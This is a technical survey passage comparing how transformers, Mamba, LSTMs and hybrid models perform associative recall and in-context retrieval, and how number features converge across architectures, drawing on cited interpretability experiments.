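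Networks can also differ when each sequence comes from a new source. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, generated every sequence from a new hidden Markov model with five states and described that model at the start of the sequence. A network therefore had to read the source's probabilities from the input instead of storing them in its weights. Transformers and Mamba learned to update beliefs about the hidden state, but LSTMs didn't, although they had more parameters than either. The activations in Mamba's last layer formed five clusters, one for each hidden state.

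Agarwal and colleagues conclude that LSTMs can accumulate evidence about something fixed but can't carry beliefs forward when the hidden state changes. The Mess3 results contradict that as a general claim, because Mess3's hidden state also changes and an LSTM represented the beliefs almost perfectly. A narrower explanation fits both studies. An LSTM can learn the update for one source during training, when the probabilities can become part of its weights, but it has trouble applying probabilities supplied in its input.

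## Looking up a value in the context: small networks trained on recall

Associative recall is a simpler test of whether a network can use information that appears only in its input. The network reads a list of key-value pairs followed by one of the keys, and has to give the matching value. In the sequence A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1 C, the letters are keys and the numbers are values. The last token is C, so the answer is 3. The pairs change from one sequence to the next, so the network can't store them in its weights.

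### Two ways to find the value

In a transformer, the final C can attend to the first C, but copying from there doesn't retrieve the 3 that follows it, because the vector at the first C depends only on that token and earlier ones.

Two-layer transformers solve this problem with a procedure called induction. In the first layer, the token 3 attends to the token before it, so its vector also records that it follows C. In the second layer, the query from the final C matches that record, and attention copies the 3.

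The alternative is direct retrieval, in which a single layer produces the answer at the final token. The two procedures leave information about the first C in different places after the first of two layers:

| Procedure | Position of the key's information after the first layer |
|---|---|
| Induction | the value, 3 |
| Direct retrieval in the first layer | the final C, which already holds the answer |
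| Direct retrieval in the second layer | still the first C |

A one-layer transformer can perform recall in principle. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, explains that it can gather most of the context into one position and process it with the feedforward neurons. This is inefficient. On a test with 500 tokens, one layer needed a width of 128, while two layers needed only 16. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer one to solve that task.

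### Seven architectures on one task

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Evaluation of Transformers and State Space Models*, trained two-layer versions of seven architectures to see which procedure each would learn. Three were softmax attention, Mamba and DeltaNet. Another three rely on convolution:

- BaseConv multiplies a transformed copy of each token's vector, entry by entry, by a convolution over the sequence.
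- Hyena also combines multiplication with convolution, using filters as long as the sequence.
- H3 uses state-space layers with constant weights, which are equivalent to long convolutions.

The seventh, Based, comes from *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024). It alternates linear attention with BaseConv layers, which here have a short filter.

The task had a vocabulary of 8,192 keys and values, with 32 pairs and one query in each sequence. Arora and colleagues trained each architecture at five widths from 16 to 256, tried a range of learning rates, and measured the probability each network gave the right answer.

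They then replaced the first occurrence of the queried key with another token, which removes the information needed to answer. Next, they restored the original activations at a single position, just before the second layer, and checked whether the right answer came back. If restoring the activations at the value is enough, the network uses induction. At a width of 256, the average probabilities of the right answer were:

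| Network | Original | Key replaced | Restored at key | Restored at value | Restored at query |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax attention | 100% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 100% | 4.3% |
| Based | 98.5% | 7.4% | 8.3% | 98.5% | 7.1% |
| Mamba | 90.3% | 4.9% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 90.3% |
| DeltaNet | 84.8% | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 84.7% |
| Hyena | 29.9% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 29.9% |
| BaseConv | 8.5% | 7.8% | 8.1% | 8.3% | 8.2% |
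| H3 | 1.0% | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

Softmax attention was essentially perfect at widths of 32 and above, and Based peaked at 98.9% at a width of 128. Both use induction. Mamba, DeltaNet and Hyena retrieve the value directly, and the answer reaches the query by the end of the first layer, except in a Mamba network with a width of 32, where it arrives in the second. BaseConv and H3 did too poorly for the test to identify a procedure. Replacing the key barely changed BaseConv's score, so it hardly used the key.

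Tests of one-layer networks confirmed this division. At a width of 256, Mamba's accuracy was 96.3% with one layer and 91.3% with two, so it doesn't need the second. Attention and Based both failed with one layer. Based's failure is weak evidence about linear attention, though, because a one-layer Based network contains only the convolution.

Attention also needs information about token positions. Without position embeddings, which provide this information, its accuracy fell from 100% to 5.6%. This makes sense if the first step of induction is to find the previous token. A convolution has position information built in, because each of its weights applies to tokens at a fixed distance.

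### Inside Mamba's layer

The test so far shows only where information is between layers. Direct retrieval could still take several steps inside one layer, since each Mamba layer contains both a short convolution and an SSM.

Arora and colleagues first changed the width of Mamba's convolution, which normally covers four tokens. Mamba failed when they removed the convolution or limited it to the current token. It succeeded once the convolution covered two tokens, the current one and the one before it. Based also failed when they replaced its short convolution with a long one.

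They then repeated the restoration test inside the layer, restoring only the convolution's output. In nine of the ten Mamba networks that had learned the task to a meaningful degree, the first layer's convolution carried the key's information to the next key. In the example, the vector at F contains information about C, and the filter also covers the 3 between them. In the tenth network, the second layer's convolution carried the information to the value, as in ordinary induction. Arora and colleagues conclude that Mamba does perform induction, with the convolution associating the key and value and the SSM then retrieving the value.

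Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, worked out how such a circuit can operate in a simplified Mamba layer without gates or nonlinear functions. A two-token convolution puts each token's vector alongside the previous token's. The layer then uses the previous token as the key and the current one as the value, so the state is

S = Σⱼ xⱼxⱼ₋₁ᵀ

For the example sequence, the state stores A→2, 2→C, C→3, 3→F, F→9, 9→D, D→1 and 1→C. If q is the vector of the final C, the output is

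y = Sq = Σⱼ (xⱼ₋₁·q) xⱼ

When different tokens have perpendicular vectors of length 1, the product xⱼ₋₁·q is 1 for the pair C→3 and 0 for every other pair, so the output is the vector for 3. The second layer of a transformer that uses induction computes nearly the same sum, with softmax weights in place of the products.

Koren and colleagues looked for this circuit in trained weights. A network can rotate its vectors in one matrix and undo the rotation in the next without changing what it computes, so they multiplied the matrices together to cancel such rotations rather than comparing them one by one. Almost all of the remaining weight was in the comparison of the query with the stored previous token and the readout of the stored current token, as predicted. The simplified network recalled values almost perfectly with the two-token convolution and failed completely without it.

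A two-token filter can carry information from a key to its value, but not to the next key. The nine networks that used the next key had wider filters, so Mamba can use the next key, but the method does not require it.

The shared formula doesn't give Mamba and attention the same capacity. A practical state is much smaller than the vocabulary, so the vectors of different tokens overlap slightly and every stored pair adds some noise to the answer. Koren and colleagues show that, for reliable recall, the number of entries in the state must grow in proportion to

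number of pairs × log(vocabulary size)

Storing twice as many pairs therefore requires a state twice as large. Softmax attention avoids this limit because its memory grows with the sequence. The full Mamba layer's accuracy follows the same kind of curve as the simplified layer's once one constant is adjusted, but this is only indirect evidence that the full layer uses the same circuit.

### Does Mamba need the convolution?

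Okpekpe and Orvieto (2025), in *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models*, found that Mamba can solve associative recall without its convolution. They used a version of the task with several queries per sequence and tuned the learning rate carefully. A one-layer Mamba scored 99% with its convolution and 98% without it. A one-layer attention network scored 2%, but adding a convolution raised this to 99%.

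Mamba's accuracy was near zero at most learning rates, while two-layer attention succeeded over a wide range. A coarse search can therefore miss the settings that work and make a network look incapable. But Okpekpe and Orvieto report only accuracies and training curves, which don't show how Mamba pairs a key with its value when there is no convolution.

Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, tested the disagreement in tiny one-layer networks whose states held 1,024 numbers. With 32 pairs to remember, adding a four-token convolution raised Gated DeltaNet's accuracy from 51.8% to 98.3% and Mamba-2's from 15.1% to 59.2%. After the learning rate was tuned, Gated DeltaNet reached 87.0% without the convolution and 99.9% with it. Tuning hardly helped Mamba-2, which never averaged more than 17.2% without the convolution.

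So some recurrent layers can do recall without the convolution, but it can make a very large difference when memory is tight. At a width of 128 instead of 32, every design that Boesch and Wee compared solved the task. This doesn't fully reconcile the studies, which also differ in the number of queries per sequence and the version of Mamba they use. But it shows that comparing Mamba with a recurrent layer that lacks a convolution may mostly measure the effect of the convolution.

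Boesch and Wee also found a case in which training was the obstacle. They gave two-layer networks four pairs, then a stretch of distracting tokens, then a query. Attention scored 100%, while three recurrent designs with different update rules stayed at chance, about 2%. The researchers then varied the distance between the pairs and the query during training. A Gated DeltaNet that read the sequence in both directions then exceeded 80% accuracy with seven of ten random seeds, with no change to its architecture. The low scores of H3 and Hyena in the seven-way comparison therefore don't prove that these architectures can't represent a solution. Okpekpe and Orvieto got a one-layer Hyena with a width of 1,024 to solve their version of the task.

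### Short convolutions beyond recall

Designers now use this small convolution widely. *Physics of Language Models* (2026), a later part of Allen-Zhu's series, notes that Mamba, gated linear attention and Gated DeltaNet all include one, following H3. Allen-Zhu found that removing the convolution from Mamba-2 reduced performance to the level of gated linear attention without one, both on artificial tasks and in 1.3-billion-parameter language models. Even filters with fixed random weights helped considerably. The benefit depends on the task. In Jiang's experiments, removing the convolution reduced Mamba's performance much less on parity and not at all on brackets.

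*2Mamba2Furious* (2026) reports that adding a two-token convolution to linear attention improved accuracy substantially, while wider filters added little. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from access to the previous token.

*Mamba-3* drops the separate convolution. Its recurrence instead adds a contribution from the previous token at every step:

hₜ = αₜhₜ₋₁ + βₜBₜ₋₁xₜ₋₁ + γₜBₜxₜ

Together with learned constants added to B and C, this can replace the short convolution in language models without loss of performance. But it differs from the recall circuit, in which one token supplies the key and the next supplies the value. Here B and x in each product come from the same token, so the new term doesn't by itself store the pair C→3. Mamba-3 may form such pairs across two layers, as attention does, but its benchmark scores don't show whether it does.

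### When key and value are not neighbours

In ordinary recall, the value always comes immediately after its key, but in language the distance between them can vary. To work out who had stew in "Ann had soup and Ben, as usual, had stew", a reader has to link "stew" to "Ben" across three words.

Arora and colleagues designed Associative Treecall, a task with this property. A random grammar generates strings of symbols with a hidden tree structure, and the network has to output the parent of a given symbol. The parent comes later in the string, at a varying distance, so a filter over fixed positions can't always link the symbol to its parent.

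Mamba matched or beat every other architecture at every width. Attention, Based and BaseConv mainly used induction, while the other networks, including Mamba, mostly retrieved the answer directly. The scores partly reflect memorisation, because the grammar makes some pairs more likely than others. When Arora and colleagues kept a fifth of the possible pairs out of training, attention's accuracy was 95.6% on pairs it had seen but 68.1% on new ones.

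They then removed Mamba's convolution. This had made the network fail on ordinary recall, but here it still scored 93.4% at a width of 256, ahead of Based at 92.2%. Restoring the activations at the value now recovered most of the lost performance, so Mamba had switched to two-layer induction, like a transformer. The first layer's SSM now associated the key with the value.

Arora and colleagues suggest that a short filter may be unsuitable when the distance varies. That may explain why Mamba works without one on the tree task, but the tasks differ in other ways too. The tree task has only 20 symbols, compared with 8,192 in ordinary recall, so the state has to represent far fewer possibilities.

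### One procedure carried out by different parts

The networks that Arora and colleagues traced in detail all associate the key with its value first and retrieve the value afterwards, but they use different components for these steps:

| Network | Associates key and value | Retrieves the value |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | first attention layer | second attention layer |
| Based | short convolution | linear attention |
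| Mamba, ordinary recall | short convolution | SSM in the same layer |
| Mamba without convolution, tree task | first SSM layer | second SSM layer |

This fits weak universality if the shared algorithm consists of just those two steps. Nine of the ten Mamba networks would fail a stricter definition of induction, which requires the key's information to be stored at the value. Whether the networks share an algorithm therefore depends on which intermediate results count as part of it, as with the clock and the pizza. It also depends on where researchers intervene, because Mamba and the transformer respond in opposite ways to interventions between layers, and the common procedure appears only when researchers intervene inside Mamba's layer.

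When the convolution was removed, the same architecture used a different layer-level procedure, which matched the transformer's. This is stronger evidence of convergence than the similarity between intact networks. Whether a network has a component that easily links nearby tokens can therefore matter more than whether it is recurrent.

However, all the networks in the table are designed to match queries against stored keys. In Mamba, B acts as the key and C as the query. Finding the same two steps in an LSTM or a GRU would be stronger evidence of convergence, but the seven-way comparison included neither.

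## Retrieval in trained language models, pure and hybrid

A language model trained on ordinary text could retrieve information quite differently from the small recall networks. Those networks learned a single task, usually with each value right after its key, while a language model has far more to learn and may need information that is many tokens long. In hybrids, the recurrent and attention layers could each do part of the retrieval.

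### Induction in a small Mamba model

Wang and colleagues traced induction in a 24-layer Mamba model with 130 million parameters. They used randomly generated sequences that contained a pair of tokens, some other tokens, and then the first token of the pair again. For text of the same form, such as "Marie Curie won … Marie", induction predicts "Curie".

They used path patching, an interchange intervention that lets the replaced activation affect the output only along chosen routes. The replacement came from a sequence with a different token in the pair, such as another surname. They then measured how far the right token's logit fell, with gaps of 8 to 128 tokens between the two occurrences of the first token:

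1. They replaced each layer's recurrent state just before the second "Marie". In layer 17 this lowered the logit by 8 to 10. The next largest effects, in layers 12 and 20, were only about 2.
2. They replaced the input to layer 17's state at one token at a time. Only the token after the pair, "won", had a large effect, with a drop of 9 to 17.
3. They replaced the input to layer 17's short convolution. Changing either "Marie" or "Curie" lowered the logit by at least 8.

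The convolution therefore collects both names at "won", and the state stores them there. In a transformer, the pair forms one token earlier, at "Curie". Wang and colleagues call this delay "off-by-one" and don't know why it occurs. Nine of the ten small Mamba networks that Arora and colleagues traced had the same delay. The agreement suggests the delay comes from Mamba's design rather than the training data.

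Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers use the same induction algorithm, but acknowledge that they compared the circuits only qualitatively. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that induction in Mamba needs longer contexts than in transformers. Its evidence is the similarity between recurrent states at matching positions, which could be high simply because the current token is the same.

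### Gathering and aggregating

*Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) studied retrieval in much larger models. One of its main tests was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. The model reads a question and four lettered options, each on its own line, and answers with a letter. Even a model that can work out the answer has to find the matching letter in the prompt.

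They found that a few heads do this in two steps. A gather head collects information about each option into the newline token that ends it, so the newline after "B. Access Point" contains information about both the letter and the text. In a later layer, an aggregate head at the final position gives most weight to the newline after the correct option and copies its information.

To find these heads, Bick and colleagues removed layers from the end of each model for as long as MMLU accuracy held up. In the last two remaining layers, they kept only the heads that seemed to gather or aggregate. They did this for a transformer (Llama-3.1-8B) and two SSMs (Llamba-8B and Falcon-Mamba-7B), then removed the remaining heads too:

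| Model | Heads kept (gather + aggregate) | Both kinds | Aggregate only | Gather only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 1 + 1 | 66.3% | 24.4% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Llamba | 1 + 2 | 58.9% | 42.2% | 38.0% | 29.8% |
| Falcon-Mamba | 4 + 4 | 52.3% | 35.9% | 39.4% | 25.0% |

Random guessing would score 25%. In Llama, neither kind of head is useful without the other, while the SSMs keep some ability with either kind alone. Scores on general-knowledge tests hardly changed in any model, so the heads matter for finding the answer's letter rather than for general knowledge.

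An SSM's output can be written as a weighted sum over earlier tokens, so its weights form a table like the one in attention. In a second test of what the heads do, Bick and colleagues set most of this table to zero, so that gather heads could use only the tokens within one option and aggregate heads only the newlines. Accuracy didn't fall, which is good evidence that the two steps are enough to find the letter once the earlier layers have processed the input.

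The agreement between Llama and Llamba is weak evidence of convergence, because Llamba was trained to imitate Llama. One stage of its training matched its table of weights to Llama's, and its gather and aggregate heads are in the same two layers as Llama's. Falcon-Mamba is the only independent example of a pure SSM among the three models.

Arora and colleagues found that small Mamba networks retrieve values directly. Bick and colleagues attribute the difference from their own result to the small networks' shallowness and artificial training task. But Arora and colleagues also found both steps, gathering and aggregating, inside a single Mamba layer, so the findings differ mainly in where the steps occur. A four-token convolution can link "Marie" to "Curie" but can't collect a long answer option, which may be why Falcon-Mamba gathers in one layer and aggregates in the next.

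### Why SSMs retrieve less sharply

The SSMs' aggregate heads also gave weight to tokens next to the newlines, which added noise to the result. Bick and colleagues attribute this to the compressed state. It may also be because the SSM formula lacks softmax's exponential. If a query matches two keys with scores of 6 and 1, softmax gives the first about 148 times as much weight as the second. Without the exponential, the ratio is only 6.

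SSMs seem to compensate by spreading retrieval over more heads. Removing the 20 most important retrieval heads from Llama-8B lowered its MMLU score from 68.1% to 38.1%, while removing 30 from Llamba-8B lowered its score only from 60.7% to 58.1%. The pattern is less clear in the smaller Llamba-3B, where removing ten heads lowered the score from 52.5% to 42.6%.

Another experiment shows that much of the difference lies in a few attention heads. Bick and colleagues trained a Mamba-2 layer to imitate each Llama layer separately, then assembled these layers into a model. It scored 64% on knowledge tests, close to Llama's 69%, but only 33% on MMLU, compared with Llama's 67%. Restoring one of Llama's attention heads in layer 17 raised the MMLU score to 44%, and restoring a second raised it to 50%, closing half the gap with Llama.

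Researchers usually blame the fixed-size state for such failures, since it can't hold everything a later question might require. *Beyond State Capacity* (Yarden, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz, 2026) removed this difficulty by putting the question first. Two Mamba-2 models, with 7.3 and 8 billion parameters, read a person's name and then a phonebook, so they needed to remember only one number. Accuracy still fell as the phonebook grew. Adding the word "target" before the right entry more than doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on long phonebooks.

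The word works through Mamba's step size, which acts as a gate on how strongly each token changes the state. Yarden and colleagues copied the gate values for the number's ten digits from a run with the word into a run without it. Accuracy rose almost to that of the run with the word, and copying in the other direction removed the benefit. Increasing the gate values directly made retrieval nearly perfect. The state therefore has room for the number, but the model often doesn't write it strongly enough.

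Linear probes suggest that the information reaches the gates too late. Each gate depends only on its own token's vector at that layer. Without the extra word, a digit's vector took nearly ten layers to show clearly that the digit belonged to the right entry, and the gates took several more layers to reflect this. By then, the model was already past some of the layers that matter most for storing the number. Yarden and colleagues leave open whether different training could fix this or whether the gate needs a different input.

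### What attention does in a hybrid

Precise retrieval in hybrid models can depend on their attention layers. Zamba2-7B has one attention layer for every six Mamba-2 layers. When Bick and colleagues stopped nine of its attention heads from aggregating, its MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, even though its Mamba-2 layers were intact. Its scores on knowledge tasks stayed at about 70%.

A hybrid model may need only a few attention heads to retrieve almost as well as a transformer. In *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, Bick, Xing and Gu (2026) ranked the 512 attention heads of Llama-3.2-1B by how much removing each one reduced accuracy on key-value recall. They kept the top ten, replaced the others with recurrent heads and trained the hybrid to imitate the original. On five retrieval-heavy tests, the hybrid's average score was 95% of the original's, compared with 49%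 for a version with no attention heads.

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, go further and conclude that the recurrent layers of hybrids contribute nothing to retrieval. When they removed attention from two RecurrentGemma models and from Jamba-Mini-1.6, all three scored 0% at finding a piece of information hidden in a long text, even when the prompt repeated the text. So retrieval in these models needs attention. But they didn't remove the recurrent layers, so they can't tell whether attention depends on those layers.

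### How linear attention builds the query

*Who Asks, Who Answers* tests that dependence. The researchers gave hybrids a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. They studied two sizes each of Qwen3.5, which uses Gated DeltaNet, and Granite 4.0, which uses Mamba-2. They treated each run of consecutive linear-attention layers as one block.

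They first cut Qwen3.5-9B off after different layers. Retrieval accuracy stayed at chance until the model included layer 19, a softmax-attention layer they call the reader. In the remaining experiments, they examined what the linear-attention blocks before the reader contribute.

The first block, called Encode, preserves the identity of each token. Removing it reduced accuracy to 1%, but this is weak evidence of a special role in retrieval, because the model could then hardly predict ordinary text either. When the researchers replaced the block with a fixed linear map that acts on each token separately, accuracy returned to 100%, so Encode doesn't need to move information between tokens for this task. The researchers compare Encode to a gather head, but a map that acts on single tokens can't link "mango" to "wood". Some other part of the model must do that, and the researchers don't identify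 it.

The block just before the reader, called Address, provides the key that the reader looks up. The researchers ran the model on two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, and moved the block's output at the final position from one run to the other. The model then answered the other prompt's question in 97% to 99% of cases, depending on the prompt's format. Moving any other block's output never had this effect.

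The researchers also removed the Address block's contribution from either the reader's query or its keys. With the altered query, the reader gave most weight to the right entry in only about half the prompts, but with the altered keys it always did. They then moved only the block's recurrent state, just before the final token, which redirected the answer in 99% of cases. The state therefore carries the requested key forward, and the block uses it to build the reader's query.

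Each of these prompts already contains the start of the answer, such as "The value of mango is", so the state has to carry "mango" across only a few tokens. The experiments don't show whether linear attention could build the query from a key mentioned much earlier.

The Address block isn't always necessary, even when it controls the answer. Without it, accuracy fell to 13% in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to zero in the smaller Granite model, but stayed at 100% in Qwen3.5-9B with the main prompt format. The reader failed in Qwen3.5-9B too, but later softmax layers recovered the answer using a weaker trace of the requested key from other blocks. A researcher who only removed blocks would have missed the Address block's role in this model.

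In larger models, retrieval is spread across several blocks. No single block could redirect Qwen3.5-27B, but moving five together did so in 98% of cases. Removing those five blocks left accuracy at 100%. In Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which activates only part of its network for each token, removing the corresponding blocks reduced accuracy to 34%.

### Moving the block between models

The researchers also tested whether one model could use another's Address block. Qwen and Granite encode information in different directions, so the researchers first fitted linear maps between the two models' activations using ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. They didn't change either model's weights.

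With these maps, moving the Address block's output from one model to the other redirected the answer in 83% to 99% of cases. This is weaker evidence of a shared representation because the dictionaries used only 22 different keys. If two models each give every key its own direction, a linear map can match 22 directions however differently the models arrange them. The paper doesn't report how many activations the researchers used to fit the maps or whether they tested the maps on separate prompts.

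Moving the whole block is a harder test, because the borrowed block has to find the requested key in the receiving model's activations. Accuracy after each replacement was:

| Block from → model | No block | Linear map only | Block without token mixing | Full block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.8B → Granite 1B | 1% | 24% | 28% | 92% |
| Granite 1B → Qwen 0.8B | 30% | 28% | 28% | 95% |
| Qwen 9B → Granite 7B | 0% | 14% | 18% | 94% |
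| Granite 7B → Qwen 9B | 35% | 30% | 21% | 46% |

The middle two columns are controls. They show that neither a linear map on single tokens nor the block's feedforward layers can explain the success, so the borrowed block must move information between tokens. The last transfer mostly failed compared with the intact model, which scored 75% in the same test. For that test, the researchers cut the intact model off after the reader to exclude help from later layers. Granite 7B splits the work between two blocks with a softmax layer between them, and the transfer left that layer out.

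However, the controls don't show that the borrowed block has to be an Address block. Another recurrent block from the same model, or one with random weights, might also carry a key forward by a few tokens. If either worked equally well, the transfer would show only that Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 can both pass information along, which their design already ensures. If both failed, the case for a shared learned computation would be much stronger.

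### One mechanism or a division of labour

*Who Asks, Who Answers* describes a circuit in which linear attention builds the query and softmax attention looks up the value. Bick and colleagues describe one mechanism shared by transformers and SSMs. The two accounts are compatible, because a pure transformer also has to build a query before looking up a value.

In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) found such a query in Llama-70B, a pure transformer. They moved the query vectors of a few attention heads from a prompt asking for the fruit in one list into a prompt asking for the vehicle in another. The model followed the first prompt's request in 86% of such tests. This closely resembles the result of moving the Address block's output. But in a transformer only attention can move information between tokens, so earlier attention layers must do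 what linear attention does in the hybrids.

Retrieval also depends on whether the question comes before or after the list. When the question came first, moving the query vectors had much less effect on Llama-70B. Sharma and colleagues found that with this order, the model relies more on marking the matching items as it reads them. Mamba needs the same strategy for the phonebook task, but its gates often receive the mark too late. Because a single transformer can switch between two retrieval methods, researchers comparing architectures could mistake a difference in prompts for a difference in design.

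The evidence supports a shared abstract algorithm for retrieval, but not a shared circuit. In this algorithm, a model collects the relevant information, forms a query and uses it to find the answer. Pure transformers use attention throughout, Mamba uses its convolution and recurrent state, and the hybrids divide the work between linear and softmax attention. No one appears to have tried replacing a hybrid's Address block with layers from a pure transformer or a pure Mamba model, which would test whether the query-building step is interchangeable outside hybrids.

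## Features shared by transformer and recurrent language models

Retrieval is only one skill, and researchers have traced its circuits in only a few models. Features are easier to compare across many models, because researchers can look for the same feature in each one without working out how the model computes it. Features that represent numbers are a well-studied example.

### Numbers as repeating patterns

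A language model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. In Llama 3, each number from 0 to 999 has its own token. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, put the number embeddings in numerical order and used the Fourier transform to find repeating patterns. In transformers such as GPT-2, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, they found strong spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10. The same spikes appeared in Mamba, in xLSTM (a modern version of the LSTM), in the hybrid Kimi Linear, and in GloVe, an older method that learns one vector per word from counts of which words occur together.

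A spike at period 10 suggests that the embeddings group numbers by their last digit. To test this, Fu and colleagues trained linear probes to predict a number's remainder after division by T, and scored them with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (accuracy − 1/T) / (1 − 1/T)

A kappa of 0 means the probe is only guessing, and 100% means it is always right.

Fu and colleagues trained several language models, most with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens of web text. For remainders modulo 10, probes reached a kappa of 85% in a Transformer and 78% in Gated DeltaNet. In an LSTM, the probes did no better than chance for any modulus, although its signal at period 10 was stronger than the Transformer's. A list of how often each number occurs in the training text also has the three spikes, and probes on that list fail too. Fu and colleagues call the shared spikes spectral convergence and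 the readable remainders geometric convergence.

### Why a spike is not enough

The strength of the signal at period T depends on how far apart the average embeddings of the different remainders are. It doesn't depend on how widely the numbers with the same remainder spread around their average. Fu and colleagues prove that this difference matters with an embedding that has a single coordinate:

e(n) = A × (n mod T) + B × ⌊n/T⌋

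Here ⌊n/T⌋ is n/T rounded down. For the numbers 0 to 9, with T = 2 and A = 1, two values of B give:

| B | Even numbers | Odd numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4 |
| 2 | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 |

In both rows the average odd number is 1 higher than the average even number, so the signal at period 2 is equally strong. In the first row, a threshold at 0.7 separates odd from even perfectly. In the second row, odd and even alternate, and no threshold classifies more than six of the ten numbers correctly. With 1,000 numbers alternating in this way, the best threshold classifies 501 correctly. The theorem shows more generally that the signal can be arbitrarily strong while the best linear probe stays arbitrarily close to chance.

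The theorem's other claim, that no linear probe can beat chance without a signal, is slightly too strong. If the even numbers are at −1, −1, −1 and 3, and the odd numbers are at 1, 1, 1 and −3, both groups average 0, but a threshold at 0 still classifies six of the eight correctly. Equal averages do rule out a perfect probe, so perfect separation always requires a spike.

The LSTM's embeddings resemble the second row. The average embedding is different for each last digit, but the embeddings of numbers with the same last digit vary so much that the groups overlap. On a standard measure of separation, the LSTM's score was about a hundredth of the Transformer's.

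### Architecture and optimiser

Fu and colleagues also trained Mamba-2 and compared two optimisers, Muon and AdamW, which are rules for turning errors into changes in the weights. They trained the LSTM only with AdamW. The kappas for remainders modulo 10 were:

| Network | Muon | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85% | 72% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 78% | 70% |
| Mamba-2 | 77% | 80% |
| LSTM | not trained | about 0% |

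The Transformer ranks first when the models are trained with Muon, but Mamba-2 ranks first with AdamW, so these results don't show that attention produces readable remainders better than a linear recurrence does. Switching optimisers changed the Transformer's score by more than the gap between the Transformer and either linear recurrence under Muon.

Recurrence doesn't explain the LSTM's failure either, because Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2 are recurrent too. Much of the problem was the lack of residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output. When Fu and colleagues added them, the LSTM's kappa rose to 85% modulo 2 and 39% modulo 10. The remaining gap could have several causes. The original LSTM had only 101 million parameters outside its embeddings, compared with at least 185 million in the other networks, and it may also have been worse at predicting text.

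### Changing the training text

To find out where the two kinds of convergence come from, Fu and colleagues kept the Transformer and the optimiser (Muon) fixed and changed what the network could learn from the text. In some runs they limited how many tokens, or how many numbers, the network could see together. In others they replaced the numbers themselves. The kappas modulo 10 were:

| Change | Kappa |
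|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77% |
| Text cut into windows of 64 tokens | 72% |
| Text cut into windows of 8 tokens | 52% |
| No number visible to any other number | 45% |
| Text cut into windows of 2 tokens | 41% |
| Numbers replaced by a run of numbers from other documents | 29% |
| Every number replaced by a random draw with the same overall frequencies | about 0% |

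The spikes remained after every change, including the last, so the frequencies of the numbers are enough to produce them. This is presumably because people write round numbers more often than others. The spikes are therefore poor evidence that two architectures have learned anything similar about numbers beyond how common each number is.

For the remainders to be readable, the network also has to see numbers together with the words around them. Those words can carry information about the last digit, since prices often end in 9 and rough estimates in 0. Seeing numbers alongside other numbers helps too. The results for short windows are harder to interpret, because a network that sees only two tokens at a time learns less overall.

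The remainders that models learn also suggest that the training data matter. In the unchanged Transformer, kappa was high for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 but near chance for 3, 7 and 9, as expected from text written in base 10. Fu and colleagues found the same preference in eight pretrained models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. All eight, including Mamba-2.8B and Falcon-Mamba-7B, had a kappa of at least 98% for 2, 5 and 10. For modulo 3, kappa varied about as much within a model family as between families. It was 99% in Mamba-2.8B but 49% in Falcon-Mamba, and nearly 100% in Llama-3-8B but 74% in Llama-3.2-3B.

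### The same feature from a different cause

Transformers can also learn readable remainders without any text. Fu and colleagues trained some only to add numbers of up to nine digits, which the tokenizer splits into blocks of three digits. If the last blocks of the two numbers are 700 and 600, the last block of the answer is 300, with 1 carried over. Each block of the answer is therefore a sum modulo 1,000. Remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 became almost perfectly readable under both optimisers.

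When every number and answer fitted into one token, the sums never wrapped around. The remainders then stayed unreadable, and the Fourier patterns varied with the optimiser and the random seed. The number base also mattered, since transformers trained on addition in base 15 developed readable remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15 instead.

A transformer trained on text and one trained on long addition can share a feature for different reasons. Long addition requires remainders, as does the modular addition that other networks learn to do with rotations. In the transformer trained on text, the feature may reflect only which words and numbers occur together. Fu and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary text learned addition faster than one trained on text with randomly drawn numbers. This fits the idea that readable remainders are useful for arithmetic, but the random numbers would also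 have prevented the second model from learning anything else about numbers from context.

### How word statistics can produce a circle

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) explains mathematically how text can shape a feature. The theory covers methods like GloVe, in which the product of two word vectors roughly matches a score for how much more often than chance the two words occur together. The theory assumes that the score for two months depends only on the time between them.

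The four seasons illustrate the argument. Suppose a season has a score of 2 with itself, 1 with each neighbouring season and 0 with the opposite one. Subtracting the average score of 1 leaves 1, 0 and −1. These are the dot products of unit vectors pointing north, east, south and west, so the seasons lie on a circle. Karkada and colleagues prove that the same symmetry generally produces sines and cosines, and the predicted shapes closely match the representations of months and years in word embeddings and language models.

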